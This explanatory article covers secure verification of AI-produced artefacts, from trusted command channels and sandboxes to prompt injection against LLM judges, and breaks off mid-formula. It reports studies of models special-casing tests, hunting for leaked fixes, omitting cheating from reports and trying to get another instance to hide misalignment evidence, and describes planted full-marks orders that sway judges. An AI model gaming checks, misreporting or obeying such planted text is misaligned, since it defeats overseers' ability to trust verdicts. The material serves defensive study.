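# Secure verification of AI-produced artefacts: untrusted outputs, trusted commands and quarantined testing

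## What does it mean to verify an AI's output securely?

Secure verification of AI output means checking whether something an AI system has made is sound, without letting it harm the computer that checks it or influence the verdict. AI systems now deliver finished work such as programs, documents, datasets and mathematical proofs. The usual ways of deciding whether to use that work, such as opening the file or running the program, can execute code inside it. Secure verification therefore needs the methods that computer security specialists have studied since the early 1970s for running programs that may be hostile. It also needs the evidence that AI researchers have gathered more recently about how models behave when they must pass a test to get a reward.

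### The parts of a check

Suppose a firm asks an AI agent to fix a bug in its invoicing program. The agent returns a folder with a code patch (a set of changes to the program), a spreadsheet containing recalculated invoices and a macro, a PDF report with links to the tax rules behind the change, and a README file that explains how to verify the work.

An artefact is any output of an AI system that someone intends to check and use, in this case the folder and its contents. The producer is the AI system that made the artefact, together with anything that influenced that system, including the files and web pages it read. The verifier decides whether the artefact meets its specification, the statement of what it should do. A verifier may be a program, a person or another model.

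Verifier commands are everything that determines how the check runs: the specification, the tests, any marking rubric, the tools, the time limits and the rule for passing. They include the firm's own test suite. The README came from the producer, so it is another item to check, even though it reads like a command. A verifier that obeyed it would let the producer use the verifier's authority, an example of what security specialists call the confused deputy problem.

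Some of the files in the folder are active content. Jansen, Winograd and Scarfone (2008), in *Guidelines on Active Content and Mobile Code*, define this as electronic documents that can carry out or trigger actions without anyone knowingly invoking them. Their examples include PDF files, word-processor macros and spreadsheet formulas, and for code the term extends to the build steps that turn a patch into a running program. They warn that loading a document can have the same effect as executing a program. They add that documents' resemblance to paper gives people a false sense of security, and most offices do treat PDFs as harmless.

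A sandbox is a restricted environment that limits what a running program can read, write, contact and consume. If the firm opens the spreadsheet in one, its safety depends on the sandbox software, the operating system and the processor. These form the trusted computing base, which is all the hardware and software that must work correctly for a security guarantee to hold. The official US definition, in NIST's *trusted computing base (TCB)*, is similar and covers the protection mechanisms that together enforce a security policy. "Trusted" here means depended upon, not shown to be trustworthy. A smaller base has fewer places where a flaw could break the guarantee.

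### Harm to the machine and harm to the verdict

An artefact may act on the machine that checks it, for instance by deleting files or sending out secrets. It may also corrupt the verdict, so that the verifier passes work that does not meet the specification, which is called a false acceptance. Each item in the folder could cause either problem.

| Item | How it could act on the machine | How it could corrupt the verdict |
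|---|---|---|
| Code patch | Runs during the tests, with whatever permissions the tests have | Recognises the test inputs and returns the expected answers |
| Spreadsheet | Macro runs when the file opens | Macro changes the figures before anyone compares them |
| PDF report | Embedded scripts or links make the viewer contact outside addresses | Text persuades a person, or instructs a language model, to approve the work |
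| README | Its commands run with the authority of whoever follows them | Names a weak test, or omits one that fails |

A sandbox can protect the machine from an AI's code and still let a wrong solution pass its tests. In *Truthgate*, Ghosh (2026) gave coding agents programming tasks whose visible tests contradicted the specification, so no honest solution could pass. Each agent worked in a container, a common kind of sandbox, with no network, a read-only system and limits on memory and processes. Claude Sonnet 5.5 passed 39 of 180 impossible tasks (21.7%), while Opus 5.5 passed 2.8% and Haiku 5.5 passed 1.7%. Every pass came from code written to fit the one faulty test, and none involved tampering with the test harness, the software that runs the tests and collects the results. Checking only whether the sandbox had held would therefore not have revealed the problem.

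A correct verdict on an AI's output also does not protect the machine that runs it. NVIDIA's *How Code Execution Drives Key Risks in Agentic AI Systems* describes an internal tool in which a language model turned questions about business data into program code. A software library screened the code for dangerous operations, and the tool then ran it directly. The company's security testers worded their questions to get past the screen and ran their own commands on the host computer. An auditor working on a separate machine could have checked the tool's answers against the correct figures without error, but the commands would already have run on the host.

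A corrupted verdict can have a very large effect on a decision, even though nothing breaks. METR (2026), a nonprofit that evaluates AI models, tried to measure the "time horizon" of OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol, which is the length of software task, in human working time, that the model completes half the time. METR calculated three estimates from the same work, changing only how it treated the model's cheating attempts. Counting the attempts as failures gave about 11.3 hours, counting them as successes gave more than 270 hours, and discarding them gave 71 hours (with a confidence interval of 13 to 11,400 hours). METR regarded none of these figures as a robust measurement.

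In *Cheating On AI Agent Evaluations*, a post from the US Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), Hamin and Edelman distinguish two ways a model can cheat on an evaluation. In solution contamination, the model finds information that improperly reveals the answer. In grader gaming, it exploits a gap in the automated scoring. CAISI has seen models look up newer versions of the code they were meant to repair, disable assertions (the statements in a test that compare actual with expected results) and write logic that works only for the tests.

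### Reasons for distrust

Ordinary error can cause these problems without a malicious model, as a case in Trail of Bits' *Can chatbots craft correct code?* illustrates. A developer ran the security firm's plagiarism detector, Vendetect, and it crashed. Claude blamed a recursive function (one that calls itself), rewrote it and submitted the patch with a detailed and confident explanation. The patch stopped the crash, but the tool no longer produced any output and its unit tests failed. The real cause was a pair of files whose names differed only in capitalisation, which the developer's file system could not tell apart. A verifier that checked only whether the program still crashed would have accepted the patch. Mistakes can also harm the machine that runs the code, as when a clean-up script with a wrong path deletes the wrong files.

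The safety of an output also depends on what the producer has read. To fix the invoicing fault, the agent may go through customer emails, bug reports and web pages, and a stranger may have written some of that text for a model to find. Prompt injection is text inside the material a language model processes that the model follows as an instruction. It can affect the patch, the macro or the README even when the model has no harmful aim. NVIDIA therefore concludes from its case that code from a model that follows untrusted input is itself untrusted.

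Training gives a further reason to treat an AI's output as untrusted. Developers reinforce outputs that score well on some measure, such as passing unit tests, but the measure is only a proxy for what they want. *The State of Reward Hacking in AI* (Rogero, 2026), an overview from the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, describes how training strengthens a model's tendency to cheat when the model scores well by cheating.

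*Coding or Cheating?* (Gui, 2026) explains how this can happen in software work. Developers build training tasks by copying a public code repository, resetting it to a date before a bug was fixed, and rewarding the model if its fix passes hidden tests. If the reset is careless, the copy still contains the later history, including the real fix, and a model that finds that fix earns the same reward as one that works out its own. Gui removed the later history, blocked the network and ran a range of coding models three times on each of 20 difficult tasks from three large open-source projects. Nearly every model still looked for the answer, first in the project's history and then across the file system. The attempts were concentrated on the hardest problems.

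Gui infers that the behaviour is a learned shortcut, having observed the finished models but not their training. Other evidence supports this. Rogero reports a joint experiment by OpenAI and Apollo Research in which the model o3, as training went on, increasingly favoured the grader's preferences over human instructions when the two conflicted. The link between cheating and general ability is much less clear. Some of the studies in Rogero's overview found more cheating in more capable models and one found less, and in Ghosh's results the middle-sized model was by far the worst.

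Telling the producer not to cheat, or asking whether it has, helps but is unreliable. On 60 of the impossible tasks, Ghosh cut Sonnet's cheating from 22 cases to 1 by adding a sentence that forbade special-casing the tests. Yet in 2025 trials that Rogero reproduces, METR saw cheating in 80% of attempts with or without the words "Please do not cheat", and in 95% when the prompt asked for intended methods only. When Ghosh requested a final report, the reports disclosed the trick in all 55 cheating runs in the main study. Without that request, Sonnet and Opus mentioned it in none of 52. AISI, the UK's AI Security Institute, found that every model it tested for cheating on cybersecurity tasks attempted it, and that models did not reliably report it when asked. A producer's account of its own work is therefore useful evidence, but it cannot replace a check.

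The remaining reason is that the model may pursue aims of its own and treat the check as an obstacle to them. There is less evidence for this, but it is no longer only theoretical. According to Rogero, Anthropic found that models which learned to cheat in training were also far more likely to deceive, disrupt monitors and sabotage safety research. The GPT-5.6 Sol incidents that OpenAI shared with METR included attempts to instruct another instance of the model to conceal evidence of misalignment. METR was somewhat reassured that the misbehaviour was overt enough for developers to see. It wrote that it would worry more about a later model with far fewer visible faults, because that model might only have learned to evade detection.

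The same precautions work in all four situations because they restrict what an artefact can do, whatever the cause. A sandbox with no network connection stops customer data from leaving, whether the AI wrote the code that tries to send it by mistake, because of a planted web page, out of a habit learned in training or as part of a plan. The verifier also doesn't have to judge motives, which is difficult. In a pilot with a small model, Ghosh's automatic record of actions marked nine runs as falsely reported successes, but in all nine the model had disclosed that it had edited the contradictory test.

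The four causes differ in how likely they are to expose a weak point in a defence. An accident does so only by chance, while an attacker or a model trained to pass the tests may keep searching for one. A defence built for deliberate attack therefore also covers accidents, but one built only for accidents may not stop an attack. Even perfect isolation cannot stop an honest mistake that satisfies every test, which only better tests or a better specification can catch.

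### Principles from the 1970s

The distinction between accident and attack is old. In *Computer Security Technology Planning Study*, Anderson (1972) reported for a panel studying, at the US Air Force's request, how people with different security clearances could share one computer. Many of those users wrote their own programs. The designers of existing systems had assumed that any violation would be an accident. Anderson notes in the second volume that these systems gave limited protection against accidental violations and virtually none against deliberate ones.

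The panel's remedy was the reference monitor. Whenever a program tries to use a file, a device or another program, the monitor compares the attempt with a list of what that user's programs may do, and allows or refuses it. One can picture the list as a grid, with users and programs down the side, the things they might use along the top, and permissions such as "read" or "write" in the cells. Anderson sets three requirements for the mechanism that does the comparing:

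- nobody can tamper with it;
- it runs on every access, without exception;
- it is small enough for analysis and testing that are demonstrably complete.

Anderson reasons that programs that bypass the mechanism become part of the security apparatus and must meet the same standards, which is how the trusted computing base grows. Anderson's example was a Honeywell operating system, most of which ran with the memory checks suspended. The whole operating system, at 200,000 to 300,000 instructions, was too large to treat as the monitor because no one could examine it completely. A firm that opens the agent's spreadsheet in an ordinary office program, with full access to the firm's network, is relying on a monitor that has been examined far less than the firm may suppose.

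*The Protection of Information in Computer Systems* (Saltzer and Schroeder, 1975) set out eight design principles, which Levchenko (2017) was still teaching from the original paper in *CSE 127*, a university course on computer security. Under one of them, least privilege, every program and user should work with the smallest set of permissions the job requires. Saltzer and Schroeder justify this primarily as a limit on the damage from "an accident or error", so the principle doesn't depend on suspecting anyone. A program that checks the invoices needs only to read one spreadsheet and report a result, so it should have no access to the customer database, the firm's passwords or the internet.

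Their principle of fail-safe defaults is to "base access decisions on permission rather than exclusion". They reason that an omission from a list of permitted actions blocks something legitimate, so someone soon complains, whereas an omission from a list of forbidden ones lets something harmful through, and in normal use nobody may notice. This second problem affects any filter that looks for dangerous operations in AI-written code, like the one NVIDIA's testers got past.

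Both principles apply to verdicts as well as to files. In *Multi-step SWE* (2026), a benchmark for coding agents, the verifier runs the agent's code as an unprivileged user that can't read the expected outputs or write to the score file. It stops the agent's processes before computing the score. A step scores zero if the build fails, fewer tests run than the suite declares, or grading exceeds its time limit. The equivalent rule for the invoicing patch is that a missing test result counts as a failure, even if the README includes an explanation.

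## Why should the verifier's commands come through a separate channel?

The README in the agent's folder explains how to check the invoicing patch. If the firm follows it, the agent has helped choose the test for its own work, so a pass is weaker evidence than the firm thinks, even if the agent is honest.

### The argument for separation

One can write a verdict as

v = V(c, a)

where *a* is the artefact, *c* is the verifier commands, *V* is the process of applying the commands to the artefact, and *v* is either pass or fail. For the invoicing patch, *a* is the changed code, and *c* includes the firm's test suite, its time limit and its rule that every test must pass. The argument then runs as follows.

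1. The firm wants to learn whether *a* meets the specification. It chose *c* because it expects a faulty patch to fail.
2. A pass supports the claim only to the extent that faulty patches do fail. A test that every patch passes gives no information.
3. For any artefact, however bad, some set of commands would pass it. A test suite with no tests in it is enough.
4. If the artefact can change the commands, the computer no longer works out V(c, a). It works out V(c′, a), where c′ is whatever the commands have become after the artefact has acted on them.
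5. By step 3, an artefact with full control over c′ can always get a pass. The pass is then evidence that the artefact could reach the commands, and no evidence about the invoices.

The commands must therefore come through a trusted channel, a route that neither the producer nor the artefact can write to.

A passing test result becomes weaker evidence as more unsound patches gain the ability to rewrite the tests. As an invented example, suppose that half of all patches are sound, and that the firm's tests pass every sound patch and 5% of the unsound ones. A pass then raises the probability that a patch is sound from 50% to about 95%. If one unsound patch in five can rewrite the tests to pass itself, the share of unsound patches that pass rises to 24%, and the probability that a passing patch is sound falls to about 81%. If every unsound patch can do so, that probability is 50%, the same as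 before testing. The firm sees the same "pass" in all three cases, so it can't tell from the result which case it is in.

This can happen without any intent to cheat. Many test suites compare a program's output with a stored file of expected results, and developers routinely regenerate that file when the output format changes. An agent might do the same in good faith while its patch still miscalculates the tax. The new file would then contain the wrong totals, and the tests would pass.

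A separate channel for the verifier's commands is necessary for a meaningful pass, but not sufficient. In Ghosh's trials, no agent passed by tampering with the harness, but the wrong solutions still passed because the tests were faulty.

### Control signals on the same path as data

Telephone companies had the same problem decades ago. Schneier (2024), in *LLMs’ Data-Control Path Insecurity*, recalls that in the 1960s anyone who played a 2,600 Hz tone into an AT&T pay phone could call for free, and that a phone hacker named John Draper found that a plastic whistle from a cereal box made the right sound. This worked because the switch received its commands on the same channel as the callers' voices, which is called in-band signalling. AT&T could change the tones, complicate them or try to keep them secret, but callers could still send any tone the switch accepted. Signalling System 7 (SS7),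 which became a standard in the 1980s, fixed this by carrying commands on a separate channel, so whistling into the phone no longer had any effect.

SS7 also shows that a separate channel does not protect against people who can get onto it, so the receiver still has to check who sent each command. A reader's comment beneath Schneier's *SS7 Vulnerabilities* (2014) quotes a warning that SS7 "was not designed with security in mind" and that private groups could use it to track mobile phones almost anywhere, with a success rate of about 70%.

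The same fault later appeared in databases. Programs usually query a database in a language called SQL, and a careless programmer builds each query by joining pieces of text. OWASP's *SQL Injection Prevention Cheat Sheet*, a guide from a software-security foundation, gives an example close to the firm's invoicing system. The program starts with an unfinished query, "select the account balance where the user name is", and adds whatever the customer typed. A customer who types a name followed by a condition that is always true changes the query, and the database may return every customer's balance. This works because the database receives a single string, with nothing to mark which characters came from the programmer.

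CISA and FBI's *Malicious Cyber Actors Use SQL Injection Vulnerabilities to Compromise Systems* (2024), a US government alert, attributes SQL injection flaws to this mixing of queries with user-supplied data. The agencies issued it after attackers exploited such a flaw in a file-transfer product, affecting thousands of organisations.

A parameterised query separates the command from the customer's text. PostgreSQL's *Overview* of how programs communicate with that database describes three steps. In the parse step, the program sends the query with a blank for the customer's name, and the database works out the query's structure. In the bind step, the program supplies the name. In the execute step, the database runs the completed query. Because the database settles the structure before it receives the customer's text, the text can only fill the blank. In OWASP's example, the database looks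 for a customer whose name is the whole odd string.

Developers could instead clean the input by removing or neutralising suspicious characters. CISA and the FBI call such methods brittle, hard to enforce at scale and often easy to bypass, and OWASP strongly discourages relying on them. Like any list of forbidden things, cleaning can miss an attack that isn't on the list. A parameterised query doesn't have to recognise attacks, because it works like v = V(c, a), with *c* fixed before *a* arrives.

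A separate channel for commands works only where people use it. The database system MySQL has offered one since 2004, but SQL injection was still on a standard list of the most dangerous software weaknesses in 2023.

### The confused deputy

Mixing commands and data in one channel does the most damage when the program reading it has powers that the sender lacks. The standard account is Hardy's *The Confused Deputy* (1988), a short paper about an incident at Tymshare, which sold time on shared computers.

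Tymshare's customers could run a compiler and name a file to receive its debugging output. The compiler also had permission to write in its own home directory, so that it could record usage statistics there, and the billing records were in the same directory. A user who could not overwrite the billing file directly named it as the file for the debugging output. The operating system allowed the write because the compiler had permission, and the billing information was lost.

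Hardy rejects the obvious fixes. Making the compiler refuse any output file in another directory would block users who had good reasons to name such files. Refusing only that particular file would leave other sensitive files in the directory unprotected, and protecting those too would mean updating a list whenever a new one appeared. The code that wrote the debugging output was correct until someone other than its author gave the compiler an extra permission. Hardy says the problem is that the compiler "serves two masters", the user and the company, and had no way to state whose authority it was using for each file.

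Hardy's remedy is a capability, a token that both identifies a file and grants the right to use it. The company hands the compiler a token for the statistics file, and the user hands it one for the debugging file. Users hold no token for the billing file, so they cannot pass one to the compiler. Hardy's paper was not neutral, since his employer made a capability-based operating system. But Rajani, Garg and Rezk later proved that capabilities differ fundamentally from ordinary access control, in *On access control, capabilities, their equivalence, and confused deputy attacks*. They also related freedom from confused deputy attacks to information-flow integrity, which broadly means that less trusted inputs do not influence more trusted results.

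A verifier is a deputy of this kind. It approves releases on the firm's authority while handling material from an agent that has no such authority. If the agent's build file can choose where the verifier writes a log, and the verifier has permission to write to the release record, the agent can repeat the Tymshare user's trick by naming that record as the log file. A safer harness opens the result file itself and never accepts a file name from the artefact.

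### What counts as a command

To determine what belongs to *c*, the firm can check, for each file and setting, whether changing it could change the verdict on the same patch. By this criterion, *c* includes several things that people do not usually regard as commands.

| Part of the commands | What it decides | How the agent's folder could change it |
|---|---|---|
| Tests | What the patch must do | The README names a shorter suite, or the patch deletes a failing test |
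| Rubric | How a reviewer weighs the work | The PDF report proposes its own criteria and the reviewer adopts them |
| Dependencies | Which programs carry out the check | The build file requests another version of the test software |
| Configuration | Which tests run and which errors count | The patch adds a settings file that the test software loads automatically |
| Time limits | When the check gives up | A setting shortens the limit, and the harness skips whatever runs over |
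| Output paths | Where the verdict goes | The build file writes to the place where the firm looks for results |
| Rule for passing | How results become a verdict | A setting marks a failing test as an expected failure |

Most of these routes already have names in ordinary software development. Many companies use a pipeline, a service that automatically builds and tests each proposed change. MITRE ATT&CK's *Poisoned Pipeline Execution* (2025), an entry in a public catalogue of attack methods, describes three ways to take over a pipeline. In the direct form, the attacker edits the pipeline's configuration file. In the indirect form, the attacker instead changes something that file refers to, such as a build file, a script, a unit test or a linter (a program that checks code for common mistakes). In the public form, someone without direct access to the repository proposes a change from a copy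 of it, and the proposal triggers part of the pipeline. Even the branch name in such a proposal can carry a command if the pipeline treats it as trusted text.

Moving the configuration file somewhere safe therefore only partly solves the problem. Palo Alto Networks' *What Is Poisoned Pipeline Execution (PPE)?* considers companies that keep this file in a separate repository that the attacker cannot edit. The build tool still runs whatever commands are in the build file, which arrives with the code. In the running example, the firm could fully protect its list of tests and still run the agent's instructions as soon as it builds the patch.

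Even specialists miss some of these routes. *Who Grades the Agent?* (Houlamy, Favretto and colleagues, 2026) presents SplitBench, a grading system for coding agents that keeps the expected answers and the final decision away from the agent's code. In one of the paper's own conversions, the trusted grader used a number reported by the submitted program to decide how much memory to set aside, so what looked like a result was setting one of the verifier's limits. A program that reported a huge number could exhaust the host machine's memory.

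### A protocol for the commands

For the invoicing patch, a sound procedure would go like this.

1. Before anyone opens the agent's folder, and preferably before the agent starts, the firm writes down the tests, tools, limits and rule for passing.
2. The firm stores them where the agent has no permission to write.
3. A responsible person signs them digitally, and the verifier checks the signature.
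4. The firm records a hash of the commands, which is a short fingerprint that changes if any byte changes.
5. The verifier fetches the commands, recomputes the hash and mounts the files read-only, so that programs in the sandbox cannot alter them.
6. The firm ends the agent's processes and copies the folder in as inert bytes, without opening or running anything, and hashes that too.
7. The verifier applies the commands to the artefact and records both hashes beside the verdict. If an earlier step failed, it gives no verdict.

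Writing the commands first stops the artefact from shaping them. Zhang, Bai and colleagues (2026), in *Veritas*, apply this to verifiers that an AI agent writes. Their agent sees the task and the starting files but no attempted solution, because none exists yet. They enforce the boundary in the structure of the software and do not depend on instructions to the agent: the code that generates verifiers never loads the code that holds the correct verdicts. They also try each new verifier on work they know to be wrong, such as the untouched starting files, and have the agent write it again if it crashes or accepts them. The firm could borrow this by running its tests on the unpatched invoicing program, which ought to fail. (People who check AI-written proofs in the language Lean follow the same principle when they keep the theorem's statement in a separate Challenge file.)

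The separation needs testing. An audit of *DreamBench-SWE* (2026), a benchmark for the memory of software agents, invalidated the benchmark's first run, which had no isolation. Its developers then put each agent in a container and planted a marker file outside to confirm that the agent could not read it. If the container is unavailable, the system records a failure instead of running the agent unprotected. This isolation covers only files, since the agents still had a network connection. *RecreationWorld* (2026), in which agents rebuild existing applications, tests the isolation from the agent's own account before the work begins. A failed check voids the run rather than lowering the model's score. This rule seems right, because a failed isolation check is not evidence of whether the artefact is good or bad.

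An attack in March 2026 shows why step 4 calls for a hash. Trivy is a free security scanner that many companies run in their pipelines. According to Aqua Security's *Ongoing Investigation and Continued Remediation* (2026), attackers with stolen credentials redirected nearly all the version tags of Trivy's pipeline component to malicious code. A version tag is a movable label, so pipelines that specified a version by its tag ran the new code even though their own files had not changed. The code stole passwords and keys and then ran the genuine scan, so the output looked normal. Pipelines that specified the component by its full hash still received the original.

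Signatures might also have helped, since Aqua found that the original changes were signed and the forged ones were not. However, a signature reliably shows who approved the commands only if the signing key hasn't been stolen. A hash shows that a test hasn't changed since the firm pinned it, but not that the test was good in the first place.

Hashing the artefact ties the verdict to one exact version, so nobody can check one folder and release another. *Relic* (2026), a study of AI agents that work together as an organisation, hashes the submitted files before and after running them. It scores them in a container that has no network access and is built from an image also fixed by hash.

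The protocol restricts who can write the commands more strictly than who can read them. Houlamy and colleagues need to keep only the expected answers and a random number chosen for each run secret. Everything else about the grading may be public. Likewise, the firm can safely publish the rule for passing, but it should hide the correct invoice totals, because an agent that knew them could write them straight into the code.

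Converting existing tasks to use a separate channel appears fairly inexpensive. Houlamy and colleagues converted 180 of 202 tasks from two benchmarks at a median of about $10 each, and the converted tasks gave the same verdict as the original graders on 98.7% of attempts. Of the 429 attacks they collected, the original graders accepted 230 and SplitBench accepted none, but this comparison favours SplitBench because each conversion had to reject its attacks before it counted as finished. In a harder trial, hostile agents could read all the grading code, and SplitBench rejected 75% of their completed attempts. None of the rest exploited a flaw in SplitBench, and most exploited weak tests in the original tasks.

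### Hints and orders

One objection to a separate channel is that a verifier often needs the producer's help. The agent that produced a patch knows which software version the patch requires, which files it changed and which cases the agent found difficult. A firm that ignored all this information would waste time and would probably reject good work after building it incorrectly.

The protocol lets the firm use the agent's advice, as long as nothing from the agent can turn a fail into a pass. If *h* is the agent's advice, the verdict becomes V(c, a, h). The advice is a hint if no value of *h* could make the verifier accept an artefact that it should reject under *c*, and an order if some value could. At worst, a false hint wastes time or leads the verifier to reject good work.

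For example, someone might claim that 8,051 is not prime and add the hint "try 83 and 97". The verifier can check the hint with one multiplication instead of searching for the factors. If the hint is wrong, the product is a different number and the claim remains unproved, so the verifier can accept such hints from anyone.

Much of what the README contains can be handled in the same way. If the agent suggests extra tests, the firm can run them in a separate sandbox and require the patch to pass both sets, so that an added test can only make acceptance harder. If the README asks for a particular software version, the firm can treat the request as a choice from its own approved list. OWASP recommends this approach for the parts of a database query that cannot be parameters, such as table names. The user's input selects one of several names that the programmer has already written, and anything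 else causes an error. If the agent reports that it has corrected an invoice, the firm checks the invoice itself. Zhang and colleagues design their verifiers so that the agent's messages cannot override the database where the database can settle the matter, because an agent can write that it has cancelled a booking without doing so.

The distinction becomes harder to keep when the firm has to build the patch. A build file is a list of instructions, and the firm has to follow some of them to test the program. It can confine the effect of the agent's instructions by running the build in a sandbox with no access to the tests or the result file, and by treating whatever comes out as another untrusted artefact.

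An approved list can also be too permissive. If one approved version contains an old library that fails to detect rounding errors, an agent with a free choice can pick that version. OWASP warns of a similar problem in databases, where an attacker replaces one valid value with another that the program is allowed to use but the attacker is not. Every option on the list therefore has to be strict enough to justify a pass on its own.

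An agent can also use hints to influence what the check covers without changing any rule. If a reviewer has one hour and the agent suggests in the README looking at the tax calculation, the reviewer may never reach the currency conversion. The firm can limit this by fixing in advance a minimum that the reviewer must examine, and letting hints guide only the remaining time. This works less well for a large artefact, because the minimum may cover very little of it.

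The most difficult case is a mistake in the commands themselves. Tests that someone wrote without seeing any solution will sometimes reject a good one, and Zhang and colleagues found that AI-written verifiers mostly made this error. Suppose the patch fails a test and the agent explains, correctly, that the test uses last year's tax rate. The firm ought to change the test, but *c* would then depend partly on *a*, which the protocol was meant to prevent, and an agent with a bad patch could offer an equally convincing explanation. The firm should therefore treat the objection as a hint about the specification. Someone checks the tax rate in an independent source, issues a new signed version of the commands, and runs them on the patch and on work known to be faulty. That person has still read the agent's argument and may have been persuaded by it, which a hash cannot detect.

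A database can distinguish a parameterised query from its values because they arrive in separate steps. A language model used as a verifier receives its instructions and the artefact as one stream of text, so it could mistake any line of the artefact for an instruction. In *Prompt injection is not SQL injection (it may be worse)*, written for the UK's National Cyber Security Centre, David C therefore calls such models "inherently confusable" deputies and doubts that prompt injection will ever have a fix as complete as parameterised queries are for SQL injection.

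## Can a language model judge an artefact without obeying it?

A test suite can't check whether the agent's PDF report explains the tax rules correctly, or whether those rules justify the change to the invoices. The firm could pay an accountant to read the report, or it could give the report and a rubric to a language model and ask for a score. Schools, recruiters and AI developers use models this way, as "LLM judges", because they are cheap and fast. The best recent judges ignore most instructions in the material they assess, but their design doesn't guarantee that they will.

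### One sequence of tokens

A language model reads text as tokens, which are words or pieces of words, and writes its answer by repeatedly predicting the next token. The firm's software joins the rubric and the report into one sequence before the model reads either. The firm wants V(c, a), with the commands *c* and the artefact *a* in separate places. What it gets is

v = M(c ⊕ a)

where *M* is the model and ⊕ means joining two texts end to end. The software can mark where the report begins, but the mark is just more tokens in the same sequence. The model has learned in training to give such marks some weight, and other tokens may outweigh them.

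For this reason, David C doubts that prompt injection will ever get a fix as complete as the parameterised query. In David C's example, a recruiter's system asks a model to score CVs, and a candidate hides a line in a CV telling the model to approve it. Developers can train the model to ignore such lines, mark the CV as data or try to detect the attack, but each method adds a distinction that the technology does not make. David C advises organisations that cannot tolerate the remaining risk to consider not using a language model for the job.

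A judge can still read an order without obeying it. A human examiner who finds "give this full marks" in an essay reads it along with the rest and ignores it. Recent models often do the same, but unlike with a database, the firm has to measure how often.

### How often judges obey

In *This is an Excellent Paper* (Wanjura, Shapiro and colleagues, 2026), a Wharton business school study, language models marked 72 student papers and 72 research papers out of ten. Each paper came in seven versions. One was clean, and the other six contained an order to award full marks, written as a single sentence or a long paragraph and placed at the beginning, middle or end. Each model marked every version ten times, for about 40,000 gradings in all. The order raised scores by an average of 2.6 percentage points, or about a quarter of a mark, on Claude Opus 4.5, Gemini 3 Pro and GPT-5.2. It raised them by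 nearly 20 points on GPT-4o mini, an older and smaller model. Gemini 3 Pro was more susceptible than the other two stronger models to the long order, which raised its scores for research papers by more than 10 points unless it came at the end.

The three stronger models mentioned the planted order in only 1.4% of trials, so a firm can't assume a document is clean because the judge reports nothing. In some trials, the models may have kept quiet because they were obeying the order. The long version told the model not to mention the message, and models mentioned it in 0.6% of trials, compared with 2.3% for the single-sentence version.

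A second grading study had much worse results. Li, Filippov and colleagues (2026), in *Important You should give me full credits!*, collected 100 real student answers to each of 30 questions and tested five graders. Their attackers knew neither the questions nor the rubric and used the same text for every answer. Some texts were handwritten orders, and another AI system refined others using the scores. A third kind contained no orders, only invented grading examples in which every answer had earned full marks. On average, 56.9% of attacks raised the score. Claude Sonnet 4.6 resisted the first two kinds almost completely but was vulnerable to the invented examples, which resemble the sample gradings that teachers legitimately put in a judge's instructions.

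The two studies are less contradictory than they look. Li and colleagues counted any increase in the grade as a success, so a small rise, or one due to chance variation between two gradings, counted as much as a jump to full marks. Most of their graders were small or inexpensive models, and their strongest attack was one that Wanjura and colleagues did not try.

The firm needs to know how often planted text lifts a bad report over the pass mark. *LLM-as-a-Reviewer* (2026) measured this for 12 models reviewing papers submitted to AI conferences. It reports that text invisible to human readers lifted 65–76% of low-scoring papers above the acceptance threshold when the reviewer was GPT-4o mini or one of Google's Gemini models. OpenAI's GPT-5 models were far more resistant.

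Some judges now react in the opposite way. *To Jev or Not to Jev* (2026), a November comparison of different kinds of judge, found that the accuracy of Anthropic's small model Haiku rose from 74.6% to 88.1% when the test material contained a planted note to the evaluator. Haiku apparently counted the note as evidence against the answer that contained it. The same kind of note fooled another small judge, Qwen3.5-4B, 77.3% of the time. Haiku's reaction is safer than obeying the note, but the planted text still affects the verdict. A judge like this might mark down the agent's report for honestly quoting a customer's email that contained such an order.

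Text can also mislead a judge without giving it an instruction. In *The Effect of Multi-Lingual and Keyword Adversarial Injection on LLM Relevance Judgment*, Vo, Sanderson and colleagues (2026) asked two open models whether passages were relevant to search queries and compared the answers with human judgments. On unaltered passages, the models' false-positive rate, which measures how often they overrated a passage, was roughly 20–25%. Vo and colleagues then inserted either an instruction or just the words of the query into the passages, in eight languages.

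| Inserted text | GPT-OSS-20B | Qwen3-32B |
|---|---|---|
| Order in English | 69% | 54% |
| Order in Russian | 38% | 62% |
| Order in Swahili | 18% | 35% |
| Words of the query, across the eight languages | 25–31% | 30–38% |

The effect of language depends on the model. *Lessons from Defending Gemini Against Indirect Prompt Injections* (2025), from Google, translated English attacks on Gemini 2.0 into other languages, and 74% of them became less effective. The query words had a smaller effect than the English orders, but they show a limit of separating commands from data. Even a model that did this perfectly would still have to read the data to judge it, and the data can be misleading. A report that repeats phrases from the firm's rubric might gain marks in the same way.

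### Defences that rely on the model

The simplest defence is to put delimiters around the report and tell the judge that everything between them is data. This assumes the model gives the delimiters more weight than anything inside them. The position of the warning seems to matter. Li and colleagues examined attention, a measure of how heavily a model draws on each part of its input, in the small model Qwen3-4B. A warning before the student's answer being graded cut attention to the planted instruction by 54.5%, while warnings after it cut attention by 28% and 32%. In their grading tests, warnings changed the scores of honest answers by less than 1%, but more than 30% of attacks still succeeded against most of the graders. The survey *Security in LLM-as-a-Judge* (2026) cites a benchmark in which changing only the prompt template shifted robustness by up to 40 percentage points, so the firm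 should test its judge again whenever it rewords the rubric.

Developers can also try to train the distinction into the model. *CARI* (2026), a paper on attacks against coding agents, describes instruction-hierarchy training as teaching a model to prioritise privileged instructions over untrusted text. The firm's rubric would then outrank anything in the PDF. This assumes the training generalises to orders the model has never seen.

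StruQ (short for "structured queries") borrows its idea from databases. The software supplies the instruction and the data in separate labelled parts, and developers train the model to follow only the instruction. SecAlign has the same aim but uses preference optimisation, which trains the model on pairs of answers. The preferred answer in each pair ignores an instruction planted in the data. Neither method offers the strict separation of a parameterised database query, because the labelled parts still reach the model as one sequence and only training keeps them apart.

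An injection detector is a separate program, often a small model, that reads the report first and blocks it if it finds an attack. It relies on attacks looking different from honest content. Li and colleagues found that a detector called PIGuard caught 94% of the handwritten orders but only 78% of the invented grading examples. With PIGuard in place, those examples still raised between 15% and 23% of scores, depending on the grader. Vo and colleagues had similar trouble with a filter that uses a language model to find and delete planted text. It removed orders in every language but usually left the query words alone, because they don't look like an attack. When told to look for query words as well, the filter removed nearly all of them, but irrelevant text written to resemble a normal passage still raised Qwen3-32B's false-positive rate to as much as 35%. The filter also sometimes deleted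 legitimate text, which left the judge scoring an incomplete document.

The firm could instead ask several judges and take a majority vote. Suppose an attack fools each of seven judges independently with probability *p*. It has to fool at least four of them, and the probability of that is

P = Σ C(7, k) pᵏ (1 − p)⁷⁻ᵏ, summed over k = 4, 5, 6, 7

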